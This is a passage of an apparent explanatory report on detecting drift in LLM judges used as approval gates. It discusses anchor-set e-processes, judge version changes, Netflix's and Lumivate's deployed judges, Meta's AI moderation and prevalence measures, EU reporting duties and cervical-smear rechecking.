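Li adds an anchor set, chosen before monitoring begins. At regular intervals, the current judge regrades one anchor drawn at random. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the monitor records:

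gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) ÷ 2

A gap of 0.5 means the judge agrees with the human label. The judge may have been a little more generous than people from the start, so the monitor detects changes in their disagreement by comparing each gap with g₀, the average gap when monitoring began.

A second e-process then accumulates the evidence. To test whether the judge has become harsher, it multiplies its running product after each regrading by:

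1 + λ × (g₀ − gap)

The number λ works like the size of a bet, and the monitor sets it using only earlier gaps. A matching product with the sign reversed tests whether the judge has become more lenient. Five grading criteria give ten products, and the monitor raises an alarm only if at least one reaches 100, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 10%.

Suppose a judge's scores match the human labels on average, so that g₀ is 0.5, and then all drop by a quarter of the scale. The average gap falls to 0.375. With the largest bet allowed here, 2, each regrading multiplies the product by about 1.25, so the product reaches 100 after 21 regradings. In Li's test with an artificial shift of this size, the alarm on one dataset typically came after 120 new items, or 24 regradings, since the judge regraded an anchor after every fifth item.

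The two alarms together give one of three verdicts:

- If neither alarm sounds, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a set number of items after the main alarm, the judge has changed.
- If the main alarm sounds and the anchor alarm stays silent throughout that waiting period, the system has changed.

The waiting period, which Li calls a guard window, is needed because a harsher judge can set off the main alarm before the anchors provide enough evidence. A longer window delays the verdict that the system is at fault, but it doesn't increase the 10% limit on falsely blaming the judge.

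### How well the method worked

Li used two public datasets with human ratings, each with 1,498 items. HelpSteer2 contains answers from AI assistants, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items with a change at item 300. Each main test had 60 runs with different random draws. The strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

In the first test, Li replaced that judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most criteria. The largest average shift was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale. The table shows how often the anchor alarm detected the swap.

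| Anchors | How often the judge regraded one | Regradings left after the swap | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 items | 45 | 4 of 60 runs | 4 of 60 runs |
| 150 | Every 8 items | 112 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | Every 5 items | 180 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

With too few regradings, the method detected the swap in only 7% of runs. On HelpSteer2, even the largest anchor set typically needed about 500 items, or 100 regradings, to detect it. Two of its 60 alarms there probably came before the swap, because only 97% of runs count as detections in a separate comparison in the paper. On unchanged streams, the same anchor set gave a false alarm in 2 of 60 runs on each dataset.

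The other methods Li tried on the same regradings did worse. The rolling z-test raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR. Page–Hinkley, a relative of the CUSUM, kept false alarms to 8% and 3% after Li set its limit using separate unchanged streams. But it detected the swap in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

A team could probably detect this swap much sooner by regrading the whole anchor set at once and comparing each item's new score with its old one. On helpfulness, the two models gave the same score to 64% of the HelpSteer2 items, and the average rose by 0.064. If most of the other scores moved by one step on the five-level scale, the rise across 200 anchors would be about six standard errors. Grading all 200 costs 31 cents at Li's prices. Li's method needs more regradings because it compares each anchor with the average gap, so ordinary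 differences between anchors add noise.

The swap is a weak test of the attribution rule. The main alarm responds only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge mostly raises them, so Li acknowledges that the rule had few chances to wrongly identify the system as the cause of an alarm. A second test used the original model with a stricter prompt, which included instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. Average scores fell by up to 0.152 on HelpSteer2 and 0.230 on TL;DR, enough to affect the main alarm as well.

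With a window of 50 items, the rule wrongly blamed the system in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs. With a window of 300, it did so in 10 and was correct in the other 110. On TL;DR, wrong verdicts fell from 5 to none with the same increase. The paper claims 240 correct runs out of 240 on TL;DR, but its results list only 120 runs at the 300-item window.

In half of those runs, the system had also deteriorated. The rule is designed to return "judge" when both the judge and the system have changed, and the paper counts that result as correct. A team that repaired only its judge would leave the system's fault in place. After a confirmed judge change, Li advises distrusting the main alarm until the team has set a new baseline for the judge.

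Anchors that detect changes in the judge too slowly can be worse than no anchors. In the test with the artificial shift of a quarter of the scale, Li also tried 50 anchors, with one regrading every 20 items and a 50-item window. The main alarm usually went off long before the anchor alarm. When only the judge had changed, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. In those runs, a team following the rule would have rolled back a product that had not changed.

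### Faults in a single topic

Li's main monitor detected a drop in a single topic more often when it tracked each topic separately, even when the drop was severe. With the strong judge grading 20% of items, a pooled monitor missed a severe drop in 68% of runs, compared with 12% for separate monitors. The pooled monitor missed a mild drop in every run, and separate monitors missed it in half. Both drops were artificial. The severe one repeated a single very bad item, and the mild one drew from a set of 21 items.

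Li's anchor alarm also pools topics. If the judge became harsher by a quarter of the scale on one of six equal topics, the average shift across all the anchors would be 0.04. That is within the range of shifts from the model swap, which took about 500 items to detect. A publisher worried about particular topics could give each its own anchors, but it would need more anchors and a higher alarm limit for each topic.

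### How far these results reach

*Who Drifted*, a single-author paper, replays stored scores in its experiments. Each judge graded each item once, and the runs put those grades in different orders. The results therefore show how reliably the method detects two particular judge changes, not how it would perform across 60 different ones. Li calls the first change a "silent version bump" but made it by switching from one named model to another, which an appendix describes as smaller. An update that a provider makes without changing the model's name could look quite different.

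Using stored scores also means that an unchanged judge always gives an item the same score. A live judge can score the same item differently the second time, so a team can only estimate g₀. The e-process allows no margin for error in that estimate, so over a long enough period it will tend to detect even a trivial difference between the estimate and the true average. A team that ran it for months would need to add a small margin, as Li's main monitor does.

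The invented publisher's spot checks have one advantage over Li's main monitor because they rely on people who don't see the judge's scores. Li's monitor relies on those scores, so a change in the judge distorts it. If the spot-check alarm is genuine, more bad items are getting through, and the publisher only needs the anchors to tell whether the judge is responsible. There should be enough time for this, since software can regrade every anchor each night and the CUSUM takes about two weeks, at 173 checks a week, to detect the drop in the judge's catch rate.

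### Choosing the anchors

For an approval gate, the average score on the anchors is less useful than the share of bad anchors the judge rejects and the share of good anchors it passes, taken separately. The average could stay the same even if the judge began to pass more bad anchors and reject more good ones.

Collecting bad anchors takes some planning because few published items are bad. In an ordinary week, the publisher's judge catches 90% of the bad items, so a representative set of 100 bad anchors should include about 90 that it caught and 10 that it missed. Two-thirds of held-back items are bad, so reviewing 135 of them would supply the 90, for about $270. Five weeks of spot checks at 173 a week would supply the other 10. The reviews would also turn up plenty of good items. If the judge's catch rate then fell to 70%, it would reject about 70 of the 100 bad anchors instead of 90.

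With those two figures, the publisher can also untangle a mixed change. In the earlier example, the bad share of arrivals rose to 12% while the catch rate fell to 76%, and the approval share stayed at 86.5%. If the anchors give the catch rate c and the share of good items passed p, then the bad share of arrivals is:

b = (p − approval share) ÷ (p + c − 1)

With the unrounded approval share of 86.48%, the estimated share of bad items among arrivals is (95% − 86.48%) ÷ (95% + 76% − 100%), or 12%. The publisher would learn that both the judge and the arrivals had got worse. The estimate would be approximate because there are only 100 bad anchors.

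The calculation assumes that the judge treats the anchors and current arrivals alike. Zhang and Yang tested this by comparing 48 anchors with a wider pool of research proposals. When they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the judge appeared to become stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. The two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of the cut-off for 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the pool. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift, which was 0.30 on the anchors and 0.11 on the pool. An anchor set can therefore show that a judge has changed but still give a poor estimate of how many decisions will change.

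Gemma's average also combined two opposite changes. The newer version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. It also separated sound anchors from flawed ones much better than the older version. That could be an improvement for an approval gate, and a team that looked only at the average would miss it.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls before it makes any decisions that matter. They ask three questions, in this order:

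1. Has the judge stopped distinguishing between items? If more than half the scores are the same, or sound and flawed anchors get nearly the same scores, the team should not deploy it.
2. Has the order of the items changed by more than it does when one version grades them twice? If so, the team should score the items again or keep the old judge.
3. Have the scores only moved up or down? If so, the team can adjust them.

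They chose the exact thresholds after seeing some of their results. The test later gave suitable diagnoses for two more pairs of models, which is encouraging but not much evidence.

Only about 14 of the 59 percentage points of turnover in Mistral-Small's top proposals came from the version change. The rest came from regrading, since the selection also changes when the same version grades the pool twice. A publisher should therefore have its judge grade the anchors twice before any change, to learn how many verdicts normally differ.

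*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) uses a human-scored anchor set to adjust a new judge's scores toward human scores, for example by matching their average and spread. This would suit a judge that had become uniformly more lenient, but it can't restore the old order of items, because it moves items with equal scores by the same amount. In Zhang and Yang's experiments, adjustments based on 24 anchors increased the average error for both Qwen and Gemma. The older Gemma had scored all its anchors between 6 and 8, a range too narrow to show how other scores should move.

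Anchors should also match the publisher's own kind of content and be scored with the publisher's prompt. The newer Mistral-Small gave nearly all research proposals the same score but still distinguished between pieces of code. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores on proposals. A public test set with a different prompt could easily have missed the fault.

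### Keeping the judge and changing the content

Kleinkop and colleagues kept the judge model fixed and changed the items. Their data came from 600 German and English online-shopping conversations, which people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalization. They averaged those ratings on a five-point scale and measured how far the judge's score was from that average. Each stream had 500 conversation turns, and the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214.

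They also revised the judge's prompt as human scores accumulated, at turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. In one method, a stronger model wrote 12 new scoring rubrics, and the system kept either the best of these or the old one. Another method rewrote the prompt and then selected example conversations to include in it. The table shows the average error of GPT-5.4-nano on one of the three types of stream. The figures for the original prompt are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's reported improvements over it.

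| Prompt | Turns 164–214, before the change | Turns 215–265, just after | Turns 266–417, after the next revision | Turns 418–500, after the last revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| New rubrics | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Rewritten prompt with examples | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The new rubrics cut the error by more than half before the content changed, but the original prompt did better on the new content. Here the shift mostly harmed prompts that the team had tuned to earlier items, which suggests that tuning had made them too specialized, although Kleinkop and colleagues don't claim to have proved this. On another type of stream, the original prompt's error rose from about 0.5 to more than 0.7, so content shift can also harm an untuned judge.

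In one of the worst cases, the error of a rubric-based prompt rose from 0.36 to 1.10. After the next scheduled revision it was 1.33, more than twice the error of the original prompt, and by the end it had fallen to 0.44. The choice of test items may explain why the error didn't fall sooner. By default, the system tested each new prompt on items from before the previous revision, so at turn 265 it chose a prompt for the new content by testing it only on old content.

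A publisher could test each revision on both its older anchors and its most recent spot checks, and accept it only if it performs well enough on both. Testing only on new content would miss any new errors on familiar cases.

### Scheduled or triggered revisions

Kleinkop and colleagues also tried revising the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 or 50 turns reached a threshold. With a 20-turn window and a threshold of 0.4, the rubric method's overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. For a method that rewrote the prompt without adding examples, the figures were 0.49 and 0.59. Seven of the eight combinations they tried matched or improved on the fixed schedule.

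The benefit may come partly from revising more often. A threshold of 0.4 is close to the error of the better prompts in ordinary conditions, so it would trigger many revisions even without a shift. The test covered only one judge, one type of stream, and three samples. The results support revising quickly after the content changes, but they can't show how much of the benefit came from the timing.

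Most publishers would also have far less information than the experiment, which supplied a complete human score immediately after every turn. At a 1% sampling rate, the invented publisher would need nearly three weeks to collect 500 checks, each giving only a pass or a fail. A window of 20 checks would contain an average of 0.2 bad items in an ordinary week and 0.7 after the escape rate tripled, so about half of the windows would still contain none. A CUSUM over several hundred checks would be a more realistic trigger.

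### Which signal moves under which cause

Anchors show how the judge handles old content. Spot checks show how many bad items are getting through now, including kinds no anchor represents, but this escape rate alone doesn't show why. The table combines both measures with the approval share and the reviewers' second verdicts on old items. It assumes that only one thing changes at a time.

| What changed | Escape rate in spot checks | Approval share | Judge's results on anchors | Reviewers' verdicts on old items |
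|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge misses more bad items | Rises | Rises slightly | Catch rate falls | Same |
| The judge rejects more good items | Rises slightly | Falls | Fewer good items pass | Same |
| More bad items of familiar kinds arrive | Rises | Falls | Same | Same |
| A new kind of bad item arrives that the judge misses | Rises | Almost the same | Same | Same |
| Reviewers become stricter | Rises | Same | Same | Stricter |

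The new kind of bad item is the hardest for automatic signals to detect. Suppose 400 of the publisher's 18,000 good arrivals are replaced by items with a made-up claim that the judge never detects. The gate would publish 17,320 items, 600 of them bad. The escape rate would triple to 3.46%, but the approval share would be 86.6%, compared with 86.5% in an ordinary week, and the anchor results wouldn't change. Only fresh human checks would reveal the fault. The reviewers' recorded reasons would then help identify it, especially if the same kind of claim came up in several of them.

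When reviewers find a new kind of error, the publisher can add examples of it to the anchor set. It should keep results for the old and new anchors separate at first, because adding items the judge is known to miss would lower the measured catch rate even if the judge hadn't changed. Li also recommends relabelling the anchors periodically in case the human standard has changed. If any labels change, the publisher needs to calculate a new baseline.

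Anchors taken from published material can also become less reliable over time, because a newer model may have seen them in training. Zhang and Yang found that the newer Qwen could identify 29% of the research proposals and the older one 12%. The two versions' scores differed somewhat more on the proposals the newer one recognized, but those proposals were also older and higher-scoring, so recognition may not explain the difference. Held-back items that never appeared in public avoid this problem, and the publisher already has 2,700 of them a week.

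## Reports from deployed judges

Unlike researchers running an experiment, a team with a live system has to infer when the judge changed from a few hundred human reviews a week. It must also decide beforehand how bad the results have to look before anyone acts. Netflix has published its rule for when to act and an account of what happened when it applied the rule.

### Netflix's alert rule

Each week, Kong and colleagues divide the sample of about 300 messages by the judge's decisions in the same way, so that the results are comparable. The sample also favours newer titles. At least three raters grade each message, and the majority verdict counts as the truth.

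Netflix then scores both the judge and each individual rater against that majority. It uses three measures: the catch rate, the share of good messages that pass, and the share of bad messages that the judge rejects for the same reason as the raters. On each measure, the judge must satisfy:

judge's score ≥ raters' mean − 2 × raters' standard deviation

A score below the limit on any measure triggers an alert. Netflix applies this rule to the whole sample and separately to new titles.

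Suppose the majority finds 50 bad messages in the sample, and the three raters caught 46, 45 and 44 of them. Their catch rates are 92%, 90% and 88%, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 2 points, so the limit is 86%. A judge that caught 43 of the 50 would just pass, and one that caught 42 would trigger an alert.

Kong and colleagues chose a limit that depends on how much the raters disagree. When a week's messages are unusually hard, the raters disagree more and the limit drops, so the judge isn't blamed for errors that people also make. But raters can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the messages, such as one of them being new or in a hurry. The table shows three invented weeks, each with 50 bad messages. The last two columns give the chance of an alert if the judge's true catch rate is still 90%, and if it has fallen to 70%.

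| Raters' catch rates | Mean | Standard deviation | Limit | Alert if the judge is at 90% | Alert if the judge is at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92%, 90%, 88% | 90% | 2 points | 86% | 12% | 99% |
| 98%, 90%, 82% | 90% | 8 points | 74% | under 0.1% | 67% |
| 92%, 90%, 70% | 84% | 12.2 points | 59.7% | almost never | 5% |

In the third week, one rater missed 15 of the 50 bad messages. This lowered the mean and greatly increased the standard deviation, so a judge that had become three times as likely to miss bad content would nearly always pass. In the first week, when the raters happened to agree closely, even a healthy judge had a one-in-eight chance of triggering an alert.

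The limit moves this much because a standard deviation calculated from three people is very unreliable. If raters' scores follow a normal curve, the calculated value will be between 0.16 and 1.92 times the true value in 95% of weeks. A judge that graded exactly like a fourth rater would fall below the limit about 11% of the time, compared with 2.3% if the panel were very large. Pooling the standard deviations from five weeks would narrow the range to between 0.57 and 1.43 times the true value, but the limit would respond less to a hard week.

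In this example, a fixed minimum would work better. If Netflix raised an alert whenever the judge caught fewer than 80% of the bad messages, it would notice the drop to 70% in 92% of weeks and give a false alarm in 1%, regardless of who the raters were. A hard week could still cause a false alarm, which is Kong and colleagues' objection to fixed thresholds. A team could use the minimum to decide when to investigate and the raters' own scores to help explain what went wrong.

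The rule is also slightly unfair to the judge, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority they are scored against. If three raters are each right 90% of the time, independently, each will agree with the majority 91% of the time. An equally accurate judge, which has no vote, will agree with it only 88% of the time.

### Five weeks without an alert

Netflix used the judge in a five-week test with tens of millions of members. It stayed within the limit on every measure in every weekly sample, including on new titles. Three measures applied to two sets of messages make six comparisons a week, or 30 in all. By the calculation above, a judge that graded like a fourth rater would have failed about three of them by chance. Netflix's judge failed none, so it probably agreed with the majority better than a typical rater did.

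It is much less clear how large a decline the rule could have missed. If the catch rate had been 70% throughout, the probability of five weeks without an alert would have been 0.4% with raters like those in the second row of the table and 78% with raters like those in the third. Kong and colleagues don't publish the raters' scores or the smallest decline they expect to detect. They also don't report an escape rate for the messages members saw, and a sample weighted towards new titles would need reweighting to estimate one.

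No alert came, so the re-tuning that should follow an alert never ran on the live system, and Netflix has tested it only offline. All the experiments ran over months, so Kong and colleagues say they can't tell how the process would handle changes over years.

Reviewers found several kinds of fault during those quiet weeks. Some messages were borderline because of how confidently they were phrased. Others compared two stand-up comedy specials that shared the same labels but came from very different cultural settings. Still others met every required criterion but were confusing or odd to read. These faults didn't necessarily affect the agreement scores, because the judge and the raters grade by the same criteria and can agree perfectly about a message that shouldn't have been published.

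A publisher could look for such faults by also asking reviewers in the spot check whether they would publish the item, regardless of the criteria. Complaints are a poor substitute for this question. Netflix received none about the quality of the messages during the test, but few people would bother to report one odd sentence about a film.

### A gate that failed nothing

Netflix's judge controls what members see, but at Lumivate the judge's scores had no effect on the gate. Zhang and colleagues at Lumivate tested the company's ordering assistant, which takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand, on generated conversations in which the customer spoke five to nine times. The gate failed none of the 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects.

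Many of the defects involved several turns of conversation. In one test, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy, and tells the assistant to confirm the order anyway. To respond safely, the assistant has to check the items already in the cart for dairy. A judge that looks mainly at the final reply can easily miss a failure to check.

The judge scored each conversation on whether the assistant had understood the request, kept to the brand's voice, and personalized its replies. It could also write a note about a suspected bug. It had no category for whether the cart was correct or the customer had confirmed the order. The judge lacked a category for half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers confirmed across the study.

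The judge did detect many of these problems. In a separate set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about 125, and 114 of the notes described a fault in the confirmation or the cart. It filed 113 of those under "brand voice". All 220 conversations passed the gate, which did not use the judge's quality scores and failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response, or broke a fixed rule that software checked at each turn. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the assistant had not responded.

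The "one in five" in the paper's title therefore describes this gate and is weak evidence of how well language models can detect such defects. Connecting the notes to the gate might not have solved the problem either. The judge wrote notes about 57% of the 220 conversations, while the two annotators who labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output found defects in only 11% and 19% of them. Even allowing for defects that the annotators missed, a gate that acted on every note would probably reject many good conversations. The team would first need to measure how often the notes were right.

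### Why monitoring for drift would not have helped

Lumivate's gate had this fault from the start, so comparing its results from month to month would have shown no quality failures each time. The assistant later got worse in some respects. After the team had repaired earlier faults, a batch of 160 conversations revealed 14 more recurring problems, none of which the gate had reported. Several were old faults that had returned.

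Random human checks would have revealed the problem almost at once. At the defect rates the two annotators found, 20 checks have a 91% to 98% chance of including at least one defective conversation. A single miss doesn't prove that a gate is broken, since every gate misses some defects. But a reviewer who saw that the judge had described the defect and the gate had still passed the conversation would have good reason to ask why.

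Conversations with real customers would probably contain fewer defects than these tests, which deliberately included many difficult situations. If 3% of conversations were defective, 20 checks would have a 46% chance of finding at least one defective conversation, and 100 checks would have a 95% chance. The count of 23 defects is also uncertain because it relies on one analyst, although the blind annotation suggests that one person is more likely to miss defects than to invent them.

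The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true defect rate from the gate's own figure. The gate's verdicts didn't depend on quality, so it would have failed 0 of 100 conversations whether 10 or 60 were defective.

If a gate flags something, its reported defect rate can at least be corrected, though the correction may be very large. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate like theirs reported defects in 10% of conversations, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%. They present this range as an illustration because they had to assume the false-flag rate and used a catch rate for recurring problems in place of one for individual conversations.

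A publisher can test for a disconnected gate before launch by sending known bad items through the whole system, up to the point of publication. Ten items would be enough for a first test, because even a judge that caught only 25% of bad items would let all ten through 6% of the time. Testing the judge separately could miss the fault, since Lumivate's judge often described the problem correctly but the system ignored it.

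### Meta's move to language models

Meta uses automated judgement on a much larger scale. Most posts on Facebook and Instagram appear immediately, and software or people then decide which to remove. A model that leaves a post up has in effect approved it, so Meta's moderation has a close equivalent to the escape rate.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* describes a test in which large language models detected impersonation of celebrities better than the company's existing automation and human reviewers. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would deploy more advanced systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new systems use language models and that the contractors include Accenture.

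The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarizes a Financial Times report that language models replaced about half of human moderation requests in 2025, and that Meta wanted to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta had also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Changing the judge while giving it more of the work makes it harder to tell what caused any change in the results.

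Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to compare each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and to deploy a system only once it consistently outperforms current methods. Meta says it tracks accuracy and watches for unexpected changes after deployment, but it gives no sampling rate, alarm limit or results for this monitoring.

The main published evidence is one sentence in a statement to the Guardian, which Dupré quotes in full in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). According to the statement, Meta's latest tests found that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more actual violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that these tests were internal, that nobody checked them independently, and that Meta did not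 explain how it ran them, what counted as a mistake, or which languages they covered.

Both figures are relative, so their meaning depends on how well the human reviewers did. If the reviewers caught 50% of violations, catching 10% more would raise the catch rate to 55% and reduce missed violations by a tenth. If they caught 80%, the same improvement would raise the rate to 88% and reduce missed violations by two-fifths.

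Employees who spoke anonymously to the Guardian said the systems often misunderstand context, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. According to Infobae, they also said each fault reaches more users because the software acts much faster than people. Some moderation teams had shrunk to half their former size, and staff found it harder to reach anyone who could reverse a mistake. An insider quoted by the Financial Times said there wasn't enough oversight for such a rapid rollout.

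Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose nine-tenths of human reviewers' mistakes occur in widely used languages and one-tenth in the rest. If the new systems make 20% fewer mistakes in the first group and 50% more in the second, the total falls by 13%, but moderation gets much worse for people who use the smaller languages. Meta could settle the question by publishing averages for each language, without revealing anything about how its models work.

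Outside counts of wrongful removals can't settle whether a deployed judge has drifted. Infobae reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The rise deserves attention, but the group records only the cases it learns about, and it may be hearing of more because it is better known. The counts also don't establish that every removal was wrong or that AI caused it.

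Appeals are no better as a sample, because they come only from people who know how to appeal and think it worth the trouble. Repro Uncensored could document a response in only 98 of its 296 cases with a reported appeal. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who appeal a wrongful ban often deal with AI again, although Meta says humans make the final decision on appeals when it disables an account. If a similar model makes both decisions, the second may well repeat the first one's mistake, and a low rate of successful appeals would then wrongly suggest that the original decisions were accurate.

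### Measuring what stays up

Meta uses random samples to measure its overall results. Its main measure is prevalence, the share of all content views that go to content that breaks a given rule. Reviewers label the content in each sampled view. A second person may label the same sample, with a third to break ties.

Sampling views gives a different answer from sampling items. Suppose each of the invented publisher's 17,300 items gets 100 views, except one bad item that gets 100,000. The escape rate is still 1.16%, but 6.6% of all views are of bad items. Prevalence also reflects how quickly a platform acts, because a post removed within minutes collects few views. A publisher that cares mainly about harm to readers could sample views too, as long as it records them. To check whether the judge has changed, the publisher should still sample items, because one popular mistake could dominate a sample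 of views.

YouTube publishes a similar measure, called the violative view rate, which is the share of views that go to videos that break its rules.

Measuring rare violations takes very large samples. Meta reports that adult nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. To get a 95% range that narrow from a simple random sample, reviewers would need to label more than a million views. Meta uses stratified sampling to reduce the work, and for the rarest violations it publishes only an upper limit.

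Prevalence can change for any of the reasons that affect spot checks, and Meta's reports include several examples. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and procedures that affected how people labelled the samples. A team that treated the figure as an alarm might have spent weeks looking for a fault in its software.

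In Meta's next figures, from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% of views to 0.20–0.21%. Meta attributes the rise to events in the world, which would make it a case of content shift. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to the 0.07–0.08% given above, and Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement.

That last explanation is plausible, but the way Meta measured prevalence changed at the same time. Meta had announced in March that it was starting to use AI for this, and that the change would affect its next reports. If language models helped to label the samples as well as to remove the posts, the new method could explain part of the fall. Anything both models missed would stay on the platform and be left out of the statistics. Meta could check this by having people label some of the same samples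 without seeing the model's answers, then publishing both results.

Platforms have good reasons to automate the labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) argues that they need to update their measures of violating content often enough to notice new kinds of harm and find their causes, and it combines random sampling with labels from a language model. Random sampling prevents bias in the choice of content, but people still need to check the labels regularly.

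### Measuring wrong removals

Meta measures wrong removals by sampling the content it has acted on and estimating the share that broke the rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the method, which uses human tiebreakers and 95% ranges, like the prevalence measure. In the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one in eleven actions on Facebook was a mistake.

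Meta also reports a much lower figure, saying that in one quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on the two platforms. The two statements are compatible because they have different denominators. The invented publisher's gate holds back 900 good items in an ordinary week, which is 33% of the items it rejects but only 4.5% of everything that arrives. With hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, even a share below 0.1% could mean more than a hundred million wrongful removals.

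Meta's two measures can't give the catch rate, even together. Precision counts pieces of content and prevalence counts views, so the violations Meta removed and those it missed are in different units. To calculate the catch rate, Meta would also need a random sample of posts that stayed up, with each post counted once.

A platform that measures only the prevalence of bad posts could miss a rise in wrong removals, as could happen with the publisher's stricter judge. Prevalence might even fall, because a model that becomes too strict also removes more bad posts.

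Reports published twice a year are also too slow to serve as an alarm. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful actions for what the company calls "a very brief period". If the number doubled for three days in a 92-day quarter, the quarterly total would rise by only about 3%, which readers would not notice unless Meta told them. The people whose posts were removed needed someone to notice within hours, which requires sampling removed content frequently and using an alarm rule like the one the publisher uses for approved items.

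### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to describe how they use automated means to moderate content, give indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error, and describe their safeguards. Most services covered by the article must report at least once a year, with exemptions for small companies. Under Article 42, platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU must report every six months and give the accuracy indicators separately for each official EU language.

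Facebook is one of these platforms, and Meta organizes its EU reports by the relevant articles. The breakdown by language could help test the employees' claim that the systems do worse outside English, but it covers only official EU languages, which exclude Arabic and Hindi.

Article 15 doesn't specify how to draw a sample or which mistakes an error rate must include. A company could measure the share of its automated removals that were wrong, the share that users successfully appealed, or the share of violations that its software missed. These figures can differ widely for the same system. The invented publisher's gate wrongly rejects 5% of good items and misses 10% of bad ones, and a third of its rejections are mistakes. Any of these could reasonably be called an error rate, so a comparison between two platforms means little unless both explain what they counted and how they sampled it.

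The duty applies to the moderation of content that users supply, not to text that a company generates and publishes itself, such as Netflix's messages. Companies that publish such text therefore have to decide for themselves which errors to measure and whether to report them.

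## Rechecking a fixed share in cervical screening and exam scoring

A cervical smear is a slide of cells from the neck of the womb, which a technologist searches under a microscope for cancer or for changes that can lead to it. In the US, a federal rule, 42 CFR 493.1274, requires each laboratory to reread at least 10% of the smears that its technologists called negative. A supervisor or another qualified technologist must finish the second reading before the laboratory reports those patients' results.

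This is close to a spot check that samples 10% of items and holds them until someone has reviewed them. But the sample isn't purely random, because laboratories must also include, where possible, patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The rule doesn't specify how much of the 10% must be random.

Suppose a technologist reads 10,000 smears a year, of which 200 are abnormal, and misses 20 of those. The false-negative rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The share of negative results that are wrong, which corresponds to the escape rate, is 20 out of 9,820, or 0.2%. In a review by the CDC, the US public health agency, published false-negative rates ranged from under 1% to 93%, but some of the studies had measured the share of negative results that were wrong instead. The CDC adds that an accurate rate for a laboratory depends on random rescreening.

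### How many missed smears a 10% recheck finds

Faraker and Boxer had four technologists take a quick, partial look at 9,517 smears before the normal screening. They picked out 86% of the smears with dyskaryosis, a type of abnormal cell change. They also found 16 abnormal smears that the normal screening then missed, about one in 600 of all the smears.

A random 10% of the smears would contain 1.6 of the 16 missed smears on average, and there is a 19% chance it would contain none. Reviewers would have to reread about 950 smears in full to find those one or two. The same number of spot checks at the invented publisher would find 11 bad items in an ordinary week. The true number of missed smears was probably higher than 16, since both readings may have missed some.

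The main alternative is a rapid second look at every negative smear. Spending one minute on every slide takes as long as spending ten minutes on a tenth of them. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that all Welsh laboratories and 96% of English ones used this method in 1999. Wales later set the time at 60 seconds a slide.

Across published comparisons, full rereading of a 10% sample has found about a fifth as many missed abnormalities as a rapid look at all negatives, and about an eighth as many high-grade ones. Even if the full rereading caught everything in its sample, the rapid look would find only roughly half of all missed smears. This is well below Faraker and Boxer's 86%, but their figure covers every abnormal smear, including the many that any reader would notice, which are easier to catch than those a first reader has missed.

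### How long it takes to identify a weak reader

A 10% recheck is also slow to show which technologist needs help. Suppose a good technologist misses 20 of the 200 abnormal smears in a year, and a weak one with the same workload misses 60. If the second reading misses nothing, the laboratory will find an average of 2 misses by the good technologist and 6 by the weak one. After a full year of rechecks, a supervisor who investigates anyone with 5 or more would wrongly suspect about 5% of good technologists and identify about 72% of weak ones.

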